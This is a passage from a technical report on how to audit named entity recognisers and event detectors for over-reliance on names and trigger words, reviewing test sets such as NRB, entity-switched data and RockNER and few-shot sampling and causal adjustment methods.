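These mentions are also concentrated in rare labels. Nine OntoNotes types have fewer than 200 test mentions each. Together they contain 9% of all test mentions, but more than a third of those whose names appear only under other labels, including four of the 22 language mentions and seven of the 40 law mentions. A low score on rare labels can therefore be partly due to misleading names, and vice versa.

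*Human-Annotated NER Dataset for the Kyrgyz Language* (2025) lists names with several possible labels and labels with too few examples as separate sources of error, but its example, "British", belongs to both. "British" can be labelled as a nationality, a type of person or, in "British English", a concept, and the paper describes "concept" as one of the labels with too few examples.

*Padārtha* has 1,227 minority mentions, so sample size is less of a problem. Its labels are less certain, however, because two experts agreed on only 80% of the detailed labels in a sample of 1,000 verses.

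Cross-validation can provide more minority mentions for testing without new labelling. The auditor divides the training documents into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. If the 0.9% rate held for the 81,828 names in the OntoNotes training set, this would yield over 700 additional mentions with names seen only under other labels. The parts should consist of whole documents, because sentences from one article tend to use a name in the same way.

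With only a few hundred mentions, the auditor can also read each one and remove labelling mistakes and sentences whose context does not settle the label. Label counts cannot identify these problems. If a name has the same label throughout the dataset, splitting the existing scores will not help, and the auditor needs a purpose-built test set.

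## Testing named entity recognisers with misleading and replaced names

An auditor can test a recogniser's reliance on names by finding real sentences in which a name misleads, or by replacing the names in labelled sentences. Real sentences read naturally, but they differ in much more than the name. Replacement keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, but a strange substitute can cause errors unrelated to the model's reliance on names.

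### Sentences in which the name misleads

Ghaddar and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences like the one about Obama in Fukui Prefecture. Their test set is called NRB, after "name regularity bias", their term for relying on a name and disregarding the context. It has 5,275 sentences, each with one name to label as a person, location or organisation. The name is always a single capitalised word, so that finding where it begins and ends is easy. They built the set in five steps:

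1. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. The page for "Bromwich" links to the place West Bromwich, the football club West Bromwich Albion and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich.
2. They looked up the subject of each article in Freebase, a database of facts, and gave its type to every use of the name in that article. In the article on Kenny Bromwich, "Bromwich" is therefore a person.
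3. They ran the Stanford tagger, a popular entity recogniser, and kept a sentence only if the tagger gave the name a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. In a sentence about Bromwich's debut for the Melbourne Storm, it answered "organisation" with a confidence of 0.97.
4. They ran a second tagger that sees only the context, and kept the sentence only if this tagger chose the right type by a margin of at least 0.25. For the Bromwich sentence it gave person a probability of 0.58 and organisation 0.30.
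5. A human reader removed sentences with a wrong reference label or a context that did not settle the type. This took out only 1.3%.

The context-only tagger is a simple language model. Ghaddar and colleagues ran the Stanford tagger on all of Wikipedia, replaced every name it found with its type, and trained the model on five-word sequences from the result. To tag a name, they replaced it with each of the three types in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave the resulting sentences. For the Fukui sentence, location gets 0.61, organisation 0.28 and person 0.11.

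A low score on NRB could mean that a model trained on news does badly on Wikipedia text. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore made a control set, WTS (for "witness"), of 5,192 Wikipedia sentences that use the same names in an easier sense, such as Obama the president. Both taggers label these correctly. If a model does well on WTS and badly on NRB, Wikipedia's style cannot explain the low NRB score.

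They tested five systems trained on CoNLL-2003. The first three feed the output of a pretrained network into a second network that learns the task, and the last two fine-tune the pretrained network itself.

| F1 | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.03 | 27.56 | 99.58 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.47 | 31.65 | 98.24 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.94 | 38.34 | 98.08 |
| BERT-base | 92.19 | 75.54 | 98.67 |
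| BERT-large | 92.86 | 75.55 | 98.51 |

Flair-LSTM has the highest score on the usual test and the lowest on NRB, so the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. Rare labels can't explain the failures, since all three entity types are common in CoNLL-2003.

BERT-LSTM and BERT-base use the same kind of pretrained network, but fine-tuning that network doubles the score on NRB. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pretraining, in which the model predicts hidden words from their surroundings. When they fine-tuned a BERT whose layers had random weights, its NRB score fell to the level of the first three systems, and its scores on the usual tests fell by 12 to 15 points. The pattern holds in seven other languages, where fine-tuned BERT models scored 54 to 72 on machine-translated versions of NRB and 86 to 96 on WTS.

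These models date from 2021 or earlier. The same group raised BERT-large to 89.7 on NRB by combining three changes to training, one of which weakens the signal from names. Most of the sentences therefore contain enough context to label the names.

### The effect of selecting another tagger's errors

NRB does not measure how often names mislead a model in ordinary text. Its 5,275 sentences are 1.2% of a pool of about 440,000 uses of ambiguous names. BERT-base fails on about a quarter of these sentences, or 0.3% of the pool by this report's own calculation. The true rate could be higher, because BERT-base may also make errors in sentences that the Stanford tagger labelled correctly.

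The selection also affects comparisons between models. The Stanford tagger would score zero on NRB, because its errors define the set. A model that tends to make the same errors will score lower than one that makes just as many errors in other sentences. Some of the gap between Flair-LSTM and BERT may therefore reflect how much each model's errors overlap with the Stanford tagger's. An auditor could check this by repeating the selection with a different tagger and seeing whether the ranking holds.

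WTS cannot show whether a model would use the contexts in NRB correctly if the names were not misleading, because the contexts in WTS barely favour the right label. The context-only tagger's scores for its two best types differ by less than 0.1 in WTS sentences, so a model has to rely mostly on the name. A model that ignored context completely would do well on WTS and badly on NRB, as Flair-LSTM does.

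Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the errors on NRB to the names because they could rule out two other causes, the style of Wikipedia and failure to find the names' boundaries, which the models located in over 99% of cases. Difficult contexts remain a possible cause, though an unlikely one for most sentences, since a model of five-word sequences could interpret them. The working criterion still requires direct evidence, so an auditor would replace "Bromwich" with other surnames and check whether the model then predicts "person".

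Using both tests is still more informative than using either alone. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) used both to examine a method that adds worked examples to a model's input when training data is scarce. The method consistently raised scores on WTS. On NRB, it raised the score from 15.82 to 29.44 with five training examples per label, but with ten it did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it. The added examples seem to have helped the models mainly through the names.

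### Why NRB does not implicate the training counts

A model can associate a name with a label because of how often they occur together in its training set, the text used for pretraining, or the name's resemblance to others of that type. NRB does not separate these causes. The news stories in CoNLL-2003 date from 1996, when Barack Obama was little known, so if a model trained on them labels "Obama" a person, the cause is almost certainly something other than the counts in that training set.

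The choice of training set also seems to matter little overall. OntoNotes is four times the size of CoNLL-2003 and must have different counts for many names, yet BERT-base scored 75.3 on NRB after training on OntoNotes and 75.5 after training on CoNLL-2003. If name counts in the fine-tuning data were the main cause, the scores would probably differ more.

Ghaddar and colleagues do not report how often each NRB name occurs in the training data or under which labels. With those counts, an auditor could compare model performance on names that usually have the misleading label in training with performance on names that never occur in training. If models did equally badly on both groups, the counts would not explain the errors. By contrast, the training counts for the minority mentions in *Padārtha* are known, but nobody has checked that the context of each mention is enough to determine its label.

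### Replacing names with others of the same type

Replacing names can provide the direct comparison that NRB lacks, but only if the correct label stays the same. Ghaddar and colleagues broke this condition when, following an earlier test by Lin and colleagues, they shuffled the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set regardless of type, so a place name could replace a person's. BERT-large scored only 25.5. But if "Arsenal" replaces "James" in "James won the league" and the reference label remains "person", a model that correctly labels "Arsenal" as an organisation is marked wrong.

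Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, changed the national origin of names in the test data but kept the entity type and the training data the same. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name and scored the result, repeating this for 20 names from each of the world's 15 most populous countries. They replaced full names with full names and surnames with surnames.

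| F1 on persons | LSTM on words | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Common US names | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Indian names | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Less typical US names | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian names | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese names | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Common US names raised the scores, so replacing names does not by itself make the test harder. With Vietnamese names, BERT's precision was 98.0 but its recall was only 84.2, meaning that it rarely labelled other words as persons but missed many of the names. Every row has the same sentences and the same correct label, so label rarity cannot explain the differences.

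Scores differ much more between individual names than between the group averages. The LSTM scored 98.4 with "Chris Collins" throughout the test set and 37.8 with "Trinity Washington". Several of the less typical US names are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown, so a low score for these may come from a competing label. For most Vietnamese names, the more likely reason is that the model has little information about them.

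Agarwal and colleagues also replaced locations and organisations. A newspaper cannot replace a bank in a sentence about withdrawing money, so they sorted organisations by hand into kinds, such as airlines, banks and sports teams, and replaced each with one of the same kind. They did not replace international bodies such as the United Nations, or others that fitted none of these kinds. BERT's F1 over all entity types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese names.

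Some of the LSTM's errors meet the working criterion. In a sentence about the "bottom team" in a league, it correctly labelled "Reggiana" an organisation but labelled "Hyderabad" a location, although the context was the same and clearly described a team. Other replacements made little sense. For example, "Dhanbad" replaced "Japan" in "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title", but Dhanbad is an Indian city and could not have held a title for national teams.

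### Substitutes chosen to be difficult

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) automated the search for suitable substitutes and applied it to OntoNotes. Their program links each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, finds the narrow class it belongs to and picks another member of that class. "Beijing" is in the class of big cities, so "Bari" can replace it. For people, the program combines first, middle and last names at random. A separate version of the test keeps the names and replaces some context words with less predictable ones that BERT suggests.

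| F1 | Original | Names replaced | Context words replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models memorise patterns in names instead of reasoning from context. However, they kept only replacement names that the tested models had labelled wrongly when shown alone. They chose the replacement context words to mislead only the weakest model, the LSTM, so the two kinds of replacement are not equally hard.

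The filter also allows a more favourable interpretation of the results. If RoBERTa had failed on these names in isolation but still reached 63.4 on them in sentences, it must often have inferred the right label from context. This interpretation also has weaknesses, because a name on its own is an unusual input and the randomly combined person names may not have gone through the filter.

Less than half of RoBERTa's failures on the replaced names involved a wrong type. It got 62.5% of the names exactly right, gave 17.4% a wrong type, gave 9.3% the right type but wrong boundaries, and missed 10.8% (these groupings are this report's own). Lin and colleagues describe most of the additional errors as typing errors, but they count missed names among them.

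Some of the substitutes make such mistakes more likely. In one sentence, "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State" replaced "New Year" before the word "holiday", and RoBERTa labelled only part of it, as a nationality. In another, "Danish Realm" replaced "China", and RoBERTa picked out "Danish". These names are real and of the right type, but they are longer than the originals and contain words that suggest another label.

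The substitutes are also much less familiar. In the original test set, 68% of the distinct words in names occur in the training data, compared with 31% after replacement. RockNER therefore mainly tests how models handle new names. "Gardens" is a different problem, because it appears in the training data with a label that is wrong for the sentence.

### What a replacement has to preserve

A substitute name must have the same correct label as the original under the dataset's own rules. It should also refer to the same kind of thing, such as a bank for a bank, with about as many words and the same capitalisation. Any later mentions of the entity must change too, and pronouns must still fit. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a looser test, which fills the CoNLL-2003 test set with names from another dataset and matches only the broad type, so a newspaper could replace a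 bank.

Even careful name replacement can raise or lower a model's score. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to replace names in about 100 Wikipedia sentences with names from regions that training data probably underrepresents. Human readers then rejected sentences that were not fluent or had no clear answer. Across eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, the F1 for a sentence changed by an average of 22 to 29 points, the largest effect among the 17 kinds of change in the study.

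That figure counts gains as well as losses, and in most cases the new names were easier to recognise. Otmakhova and colleagues also replaced some common nouns with local equivalents, so not all of the change comes from the names. An auditor should report gains and losses separately, because they can cancel out in an average score.

The comparison is also misleading if the original names are too easy to find. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to find names, addresses and other identifying details in hospital notes. These details were already masked, so the researchers filled the gaps with US-style ones generated by a program. BERT found 99% of these, but performance fell substantially with details in Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other styles. The same program supplied the US-style details for training and testing, so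 BERT may have found so many partly because it had trained on examples from the same lists.

Names can also mislead through their spelling alone. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as "Adomite", which resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into short texts that could be about a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

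Flair, the only conventional research tagger in the comparison, found 96.5% of common first names and 93% of names that resemble places, but only 41% of names that resemble minerals. Few of these unusual names can have occurred in its training data, so skewed counts for the names themselves are unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini 3.0, the newest language model tested, found 92% to 93% of the unusual names overall.

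These texts deliberately leave the entity type open, so most of the mistakes do not count as errors under the working criterion. People found the task hard too. In a survey using names that language models often got wrong, volunteers recognised 66% of them as persons and also mistook 40% of the real places, minerals and other things for people.

An auditor needs a control to separate a recogniser's reliance on a familiar name from the difficulty of a new one. *ALIAS* (2026) addresses the same problem in formal specifications, which describe in mathematical notation what a system should do. It renames the parts of published specifications to test whether language models have memorised them. Since new names can be harder even without memorisation, it also measures how much renaming lowers performance on specifications that the model has not seen in training.

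A similar control would work for entity recognition. The auditor replaces two groups of names in the test set, those that appear in the training data and those that don't, with substitutes of the same quality. The model could not have learned labels for the second group in training, so any fall in its score on that group comes from the substitutes. A larger fall on the first group suggests that the model relied on familiar names, as long as the sentences in the two groups are equally clear.

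### Hiding the name or the context

An auditor can hide part of the input instead of replacing it. In the interpretability study described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found that word-only BERT scored far higher than context-only BERT on CoNLL-2003. On Wikipedia text, the same word-only model led by only 58.0 to 52.2, while the full model scored 75.2.

The researchers also calculated the score of an ideal combination that is right whenever either the word-only or the context-only version is right. On Wikipedia it would score 86.8, well above the full model, so in many cases the word or the context alone led to the right label but the two together did not. This score is somewhat inflated by lucky guesses. The full model matched the ideal combination on CoNLL-2003 and beat it on MUC-6.

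Such totals don't show whether the name or the context misled the model. To find out, an auditor has to compare the model's predictions for each name from the name alone, the context alone and the full input. If the context alone gives the right label, but the name alone and the full input give the same wrong one, this suggests that the name misled the model.

The way Agarwal and colleagues hid words makes this comparison less reliable. They hid one word at a time, so a surname stayed visible when they hid the first name, and "Gulf" and "Mexico" stayed visible when they hid the "of" between them. They also hid ordinary words, and the model labelled many of these as names, which lowered its precision to 43.1, against a recall of 64.1. An auditor who wants to test only the choice of label should hide whole names and leave the other words visible.

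A single context-only model is also a poor test of whether a context is clear. On CoNLL-2003, context-only BERT scored 51.6 and a context-only LSTM scored 59.8, but a combination that is right whenever either model is right scored 83.7. Each model missed many clues that the other used. NRB has a related limit, since its context-only tagger can select only sentences whose clues are close to the name.

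A model that labels a name correctly from context may be relying on a pattern in the surrounding text rather than the meaning of the sentence. About a third of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set occur in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1". A model can learn to label names beside scores as organisations, which works in this dataset but is no more general than learning to label Philadelphia as a team.

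Agarwal and colleagues also built an LSTM with separate adjustable weights for the word and the context. For names, the word weight averaged 0.83 when the prediction was right and 0.65 when it was wrong, while the context weight averaged 0.91 in both cases. They take this as a sign that models rely too much on words. But if misleading names caused most of the errors, the word weight should be high when the prediction is wrong. The lower weight fits better with errors on unfamiliar names, about which the model has little information.

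### Choosing a test

The cheapest tests come first in this procedure, which uses "Gardens" as its example:

1. Hide each name in the existing test set and run the model again. Collect the names that it labels wrongly when they are visible and correctly when they are hidden.
2. In each of these sentences, try several familiar names of the correct type and a similar form. If "Gardens reported a loss for the third quarter" gives "location" but most company names in the same sentence give "organisation", the name caused the error. If the other names fail too, look at the context and at how rare the label is.
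3. If the test set has too few such sentences, search for more as Ghaddar and colleagues did, but use several taggers to select them. Have a reader confirm that the context rules out the name's usual label, and add control sentences that use the same names in their usual sense.
4. If the concern is unequal treatment of groups of people, replace persons' names by national origin, and include common names as a control.
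5. To find out whether the training counts are responsible, compare the name with similar words that never occur as names in the training data. If the model also labels "Orchards" and "Meadows" as locations in sentences about companies, what it learned in pretraining may be enough to explain the error. If only "Gardens" fails, the 13 to 2 split is a more likely cause, and retraining the model with a different split for that name would test this directly.

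## Testing event detectors for reliance on trigger words

Unlike replacing one surname with another, replacing a trigger word usually changes the correct label. For example, if "rescued" replaces "killed" in "Soldiers killed the hostages", the sentence no longer describes a death. Relying on the trigger is therefore reasonable for an event detector. The detector makes mistakes when a word can express several kinds of event and it ignores the context that shows which one the writer means.

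"Left" is one such word. *Exploiting Contextual Information via Dynamic Memory Network for Event Detection* (2018) discusses a sentence about people going on a mission that ends with "250 left yesterday". In ACE2005, "left" marks a Transport event if the 250 people travelled somewhere and an End-Position event if they quit their jobs. The sentence alone does not show which label is correct, so under the working criterion, a wrong answer from a detector that sees only that sentence does not count as an error.

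That criterion also needs adapting, because different plausible triggers in one sentence often have different correct labels. An auditor can instead keep the trigger and change the context, or replace the trigger with a synonym.

### What the trigger and the context contribute

*How Does Context Matter?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared detectors on ACE2005. A network that ignored the context reached an F1 of 66.7. A BERT model that saw only the context, with the candidate word hidden, reached 45.0, and the full model reached 74.8. Unlike the context-only BERT in the study of names by Agarwal and colleagues, this one was trained with the word hidden. But its task was harder than choosing a type, because it also had to decide whether each hidden word was a trigger at all.

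They also report three weaknesses in the detectors of the time:

- When rare synonyms replaced the triggers, such as "annihilated" for "destroyed", the F1 of a 2015 network fell from 69.1 to 19.2.
- F1 was 74.9 on triggers that occur in the training data and 14.2 on those that do not.
- F1 was 70.6 on triggers with little ambiguity and 50.4 on highly ambiguous ones.

The first two results mostly show that the detectors failed to recognise unfamiliar words. The third result is closer to the problem with "Gardens", although sentences with ambiguous triggers may also be harder in other ways.

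Detectors can miss familiar triggers too. Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model on MAVEN and found that it did not detect the Building event in "We will build a house" or "We will construct a new building", although "build" and "constructed" are among the event's five most common triggers. They link the failure to MAVEN's narrow range of topics, mostly wars, hurricanes, attacks and concert tours. A model that only looked up trigger words would have recognised "build", but a few sentences cannot show how often such failures happen.

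A model can learn to use trigger words even when its training labels don't mark them. *Explainable Event Detection with Event Trigger Identification as Rationale Extraction* examined models trained only to identify which events a sentence describes. The words that most influenced their predictions matched the triggers well enough to be used to detect them.

### Triggers within a type and types within a trigger

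Event data can be skewed in two ways. The first is in $P(t \mid e)$, the share of an event type $e$'s examples that have the trigger $t$. If a few words account for most of a type's examples, a randomly sampled test set will contain few of the type's rarer triggers. The second is in $P(e \mid t)$, the share of a trigger's examples that have a given type. If a word nearly always has one type, a model can classify most of its examples correctly without learning the word's other meanings. The 13 to 2 split for "Gardens" corresponds only to the second skew.

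In *Behind the Scenes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured both skews in MAVEN, ACE2005 and FewEvent, which extends ACE2005 to 100 event types. In the table, a "common trigger" is one of the five most frequent triggers of an event type.

| | MAVEN | FewEvent | ACE2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of triggers per type | 66 | 42 | 50 |
| Share of a type's examples that have its five common triggers | 63% | 68% | 60% |
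| Average number of types per common trigger | 3.10 | 2.38 | 1.48 |
| Share of a common trigger's examples that have its main type | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Share that have one of its two main types | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Common triggers in ACE2005 are thus about as skewed as "Gardens", which is a location in 87% of its labelled examples. Individual triggers can be more skewed. *MsPrompt* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that three event types account for 99.5% of the examples of "work" in FewEvent.

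*Solving the Trigger Curse in Few-shot Event Detection via Causal Intervention* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a much higher figure for the first skew, with the five most common triggers of each type covering 78% of the events in ACE2005, compared with 60% in the table. The paper does not describe how the events were counted, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but two differences in method are likely. Its figure appears to pool all events, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated the share for each type and then averaged the shares. It also lists triggers in their base form, which suggests that "attacked" was merged with "attack", whereas Wang and colleagues counted even "built" and "Built" separately.

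Merging word forms is the more likely explanation. The ten most common triggers of MAVEN's Building type include "built", "building", "build" and "buildings", along with "established" and "establish". Reducing these ten to base forms leaves six, so the top five cover far more of the examples. Pooling alone would probably lower the figure, because types with five or fewer triggers always have a share of 100% and tend to be rare, so they count for less in a pooled total than in an average over types.

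Counting unlabelled uses lowers these shares, as it did for "storm". Zhang and colleagues found that "crash" in MAVEN is labelled as a catastrophe in 96% of its labelled examples but in only 52% of all its occurrences.

### Matching the trigger without reading the sentence

*MUSIED* (2022) explains that event detection is usually divided into two steps, finding the triggers and classifying them. Wang and colleagues studied only the second, in a few-shot setting. The model receives a support set with $K$ labelled examples for each of $N$ event types that were not in its training data, and must assign a new example, the query, to one of these types. Because every type has $K$ examples, label rarity within the task cannot explain the model's errors.

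Most of the models they tested were prototypical networks. An encoder $f$ turns each example into a vector, and the average vector of a type's examples becomes its prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(s_k^i)$$

The network assigns the query to the type with the nearest prototype.

Wang and colleagues built two simple baselines to test how well a model could perform without context. String Match looks for the query's trigger among the triggers in the support set. If it finds the same word, it chooses the matching example's event type, and otherwise it guesses. GloVe Match is a prototypical network that represents each example only by the GloVe vector of its trigger. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, so "left" has the same vector in every sentence.

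With five types and five examples of each, String Match classified 61.1% of the MAVEN queries correctly. In a separate sample of 102,000 such tasks, the query's trigger appeared in the support set 54.5% of the time. If the repeated trigger always matched an example of the right type, and String Match guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be about 64% (this report's calculation).

Two neural networks that read the whole sentence but had no pretrained word vectors scored 41.9% and 47.4%. With GloVe vectors, they scored 82.4% and 85.6%, but GloVe Match scored 85.0% without using any context. BERT scored 90.5%. A model can answer most queries by looking only at the trigger, so an ordinary few-shot test is a poor measure of whether it understands the sentence.

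Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on trigger words with a support set in which "Steve Jobs left this world" is labeled a death and "President went to London" a movement. String Match then misclassifies both queries, "The flight left Washington last night" and "Grandpa went to heaven".

### Two ways of choosing harder triggers

The usual method of building these tasks picks examples at random within each type, so common triggers dominate. Wang and colleagues propose two alternatives. Trigger-uniform sampling makes it less likely that the query's trigger also appears in the support set:

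1. Choose $N$ event types at random.
2. For each type, list its distinct triggers and choose $K$ of them with equal probability, however often each one occurs.
3. For each chosen trigger, pick a random example in which it expresses that type.
4. For the query, choose one of the $N$ types, then a trigger and an example in the same way.

Confusion sampling looks for triggers that resemble those of another type. Let $v_t$ be the GloVe vector of trigger $t$, let $T_e$ be the triggers of its own type and let $T_o$ be those of another type in the task. The method calculates

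$$d(t) = \frac{1}{|T_o|}\sum_{t' \in T_o}\lVert v_t - v_{t'}\rVert - \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t' \in T_e}\lVert v_t - v_{t'}\rVert$$

A low value means that the trigger is close to the other type's triggers and far from those of its own. The steps are:

1. Choose $N$ event types at random.
2. For each type, compare its triggers with those of every other type in the task, and put the six with the lowest $d(t)$ in each comparison into a confusing set.
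3. Choose a trigger from the confusing set with probability $p$, and from the remaining triggers otherwise. The experiments set $p$ to 1, so every trigger came from the confusing set.
4. Pick a random example of that trigger and type, and choose the query in the same way.

The table gives accuracy on MAVEN with five types and five examples of each.

| | Random examples | Trigger-uniform | Confusion |
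|---|---|---|---|
| String Match | 61.1 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| GloVe Match | 85.0 | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| Convolutional network | 82.4 | 57.2 | 46.2 |
| BiLSTM network | 85.6 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 69.3 | 60.5 |

String Match does no better than guessing on the new samples, so the samples remove the advantage of repeated words. Wang and colleagues report that existing models lose 20 to 35 points. Their detailed results, averaged over four task sizes, range more widely, from a loss of 17 points for BERT on FewEvent to 39 for some of the older networks on MAVEN.

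These losses do not measure how much the models ignore context. BERT's lead over GloVe Match grows from 5.5 points with random examples to 9.6 and then 14.8 with the harder samples, which suggests that BERT uses more than the trigger's fixed meaning. But confusion sampling selects triggers by their GloVe vectors, which makes it hardest on models that use those vectors and may explain some of BERT's lead.

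Both methods also give mislabelled examples more weight. For the attack type, trigger-uniform sampling is as likely to choose "storm" as "attack", even though "storm" is labelled as an attack in only a few doubtful MAVEN examples. Confusion sampling may favour "storm" even more, since it probably lies closer to the triggers for catastrophes. There is no human score for the harder queries, so it is unclear how many a careful reader could answer. In one query that BERT got wrong, delaying tactics "bought enough time" for a convoy, and the reference label is Supply, which some readers would disagree with.

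The test is also narrow, covering 13 event types from MAVEN and 11 from FewEvent. Its sampling changes the support set along with the query. Learning an event type from five unusual triggers is harder than learning it from typical triggers and then classifying an unusual one. An auditor would keep the support set fixed to isolate the effect of the query.

Later results with these methods also need to be interpreted with care. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested a model that first names the trigger and then the event type. Its score under trigger-uniform sampling stayed within five points of its score on the full test set, and was slightly higher on ACE2005. But they sampled four examples per type, or about 120 for ACE2005, so the margin of error there is roughly nine points.

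### Averaging over other possible triggers

Chen and colleagues describe a dilemma that they call the trigger curse. A detector that depends too much on the trigger fails on new data, but one that depends too little on it detects events poorly. Their solution starts from a causal graph, which they explain with the sentence "They were killed by hostile fire", where "fire" triggers an attack event. The graph has six variables:

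- $E$ is the event, here an attack.
- $T$ is the trigger, "fire".
- $C$ is the context, the sentence with the trigger hidden.
- $S$ is the complete support example.
- $Q$ is the query.
- $Y$ is the prediction of whether the query contains the same kind of event.

The arrows are

$$E \rightarrow T, \quad E \rightarrow C, \quad T \rightarrow C, \quad C \rightarrow S \leftarrow T, \quad S \rightarrow Y \leftarrow Q$$

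The event affects which trigger the writer uses, and the event and trigger together affect the context. The trigger and context make up the sentence. The prediction depends on the support example and the query.

In this graph the trigger is a confounder, a common cause of two other variables. It affects the context directly and also affects the prediction through the support example. Ordinary training can therefore credit the context with an effect that comes from the trigger. The route $C \leftarrow T \rightarrow S$ is called a backdoor path, and the standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, is to average over the confounder:

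$$P(Y \mid do(C=c), e, q) = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} P(Y \mid s, q)\,P(s \mid c, t)\,P(t \mid e)$$

The expression $do(C=c)$ means that the context is set to $c$ whatever the trigger, which removes the trigger's influence on it. Each term on the right has its own role:

- $P(t \mid e)$ is the probability of each possible trigger for the event. A masked language model, which predicts hidden words, supplies the candidates and their weights.
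- $P(s \mid c, t)$ puts the candidate trigger into the context to make a new support sentence.
- $P(Y \mid s, q)$ is the match between that sentence and the query, which comes from a model such as a prototypical network.

In an invented example, the language model gives "fire" a weight of 0.6, "gunfire" 0.3 and "shelling" 0.1. The query is "The fire destroyed two barns", which is not about an attack. It matches the original support sentence with a probability of 0.7 because both contain "fire", but it matches the versions with "gunfire" and "shelling" with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49, so the detector no longer predicts an attack.

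On ACE2005, the adjustment raised the micro F1 of a prototypical network from 67.3 to 76.9. A baseline that tried to remove information about the trigger scored 53.9. Detectors need the trigger, so discarding it hurts performance more than it helps, which fits the low score of the context-only model in the study by Liu and colleagues.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the ACE2005 test set has only 149 examples, so a score near 77 has a margin of error of about seven points. The data description is also puzzling because it lists 20 event types for training, ten for development and ten for testing, but ACE2005 has only 33.

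In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested reliance on trigger words more directly by adding sentences to the queries in which an ambiguous word does not express the event in question. All the models did worse than on ordinary few-shot tasks, though the adjusted model still performed well. However, the project's code, published as *Honey or Poison?* (2021), includes a script that collects ambiguous triggers for use in training, so the models may have already been trained on such words.

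### Does the trigger shape the context?

The adjustment is justified only if there is an arrow from trigger to context. The event also affects both, but the calculation holds the event fixed, so without that arrow the trigger and context would be independent and there would be nothing to adjust for.

The arrow from trigger to context is partly plausible. A writer who chooses the noun "fire" needs a phrase such as "killed by hostile fire", whereas one who chooses the verb "attacked" needs an attacker and a victim. But writers also choose words to fit a sentence they have already begun. In that case the arrow runs from context to trigger, and the trigger is a step between the context and the prediction rather than a common cause of both.

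The method is a better fit for the reversed arrow, from context to trigger. In the formula, the weight of each candidate trigger depends only on the event, but the masked language model selects candidates that fit the context. If the context shapes the trigger, the correct weight is $P(t \mid e, c)$, which is closer to what the language model provides. Setting the context would then have the same effect as observing it, so no backdoor adjustment would be needed.

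The measured gain is still real, but it could have a simpler explanation, since several plausible triggers in the same context give the model more varied examples of the event than a single trigger does. The language model can also produce words that change the event. For instance, "forces" fits well after "killed by hostile", but it names the attackers, not the attack. Nan and colleagues instead subtract an estimated effect after training, an approach also tested on event detection.

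### Rare event types and uninformative triggers

Few-shot tests equalise the number of examples per type, so they cannot show how much rare labels matter in ordinary training. Liu, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Saliency as Evidence*, compared the two explanations directly. They first note that a leading detector on ACE2005 had an F1 of about 90 for Divorce and 50 for Start-Position, although Divorce has only an eighth as many training examples. The word "divorced" makes the event obvious. In "He became the first US minister to England", the trigger "became" gives little evidence of the event, and most of the evidence comes from "minister".

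Trigger saliency measures how much a classifier relies on trigger words to detect each type of event. To calculate it, a BERT classifier is first trained to predict which events a sentence contains. Integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by gradually changing the input from a blank to the real sentence. The trigger saliency of an event type is the trigger's share of the contribution, averaged over all examples of that type.

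They compared several properties of event types with the F1 of a separate detector, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they have no overall relation:

| Property of the event type | ACE2005 | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Distinct triggers as a share of all its triggers | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Trigger saliency | 0.72 | 0.61 |

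A type's dependence on its trigger thus predicted the score far better than its frequency did. This does not show that trigger dependence caused the scores. If a type is easy to recognise from its trigger, a classifier may give that trigger more weight for that reason, and the detector's F1 would also be higher. Sampling noise cannot explain why label frequency was a weak predictor on MAVEN, where the evaluation data has more than 100 triggers per type on average.

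*RAG-based Crowdsourcing Task Decomposition via Masked Contrastive Learning with Prompts* (2024) supports the distinction. It divided the ACE2005 event types into two halves by trigger saliency and removed two components that helped a model use context. Performance fell more on the low-saliency types, especially in precision.

The weak correlation and the low scores on rare types in the 2026 study by Al Monsur and colleagues can both hold if the rarest types do badly but scores do not rise steadily with frequency after that. Al Monsur and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern across frequencies, and suggest that some of the 40 most common types in MAVEN are easy to confuse with one another.

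### Adding the whole sentence to newer models

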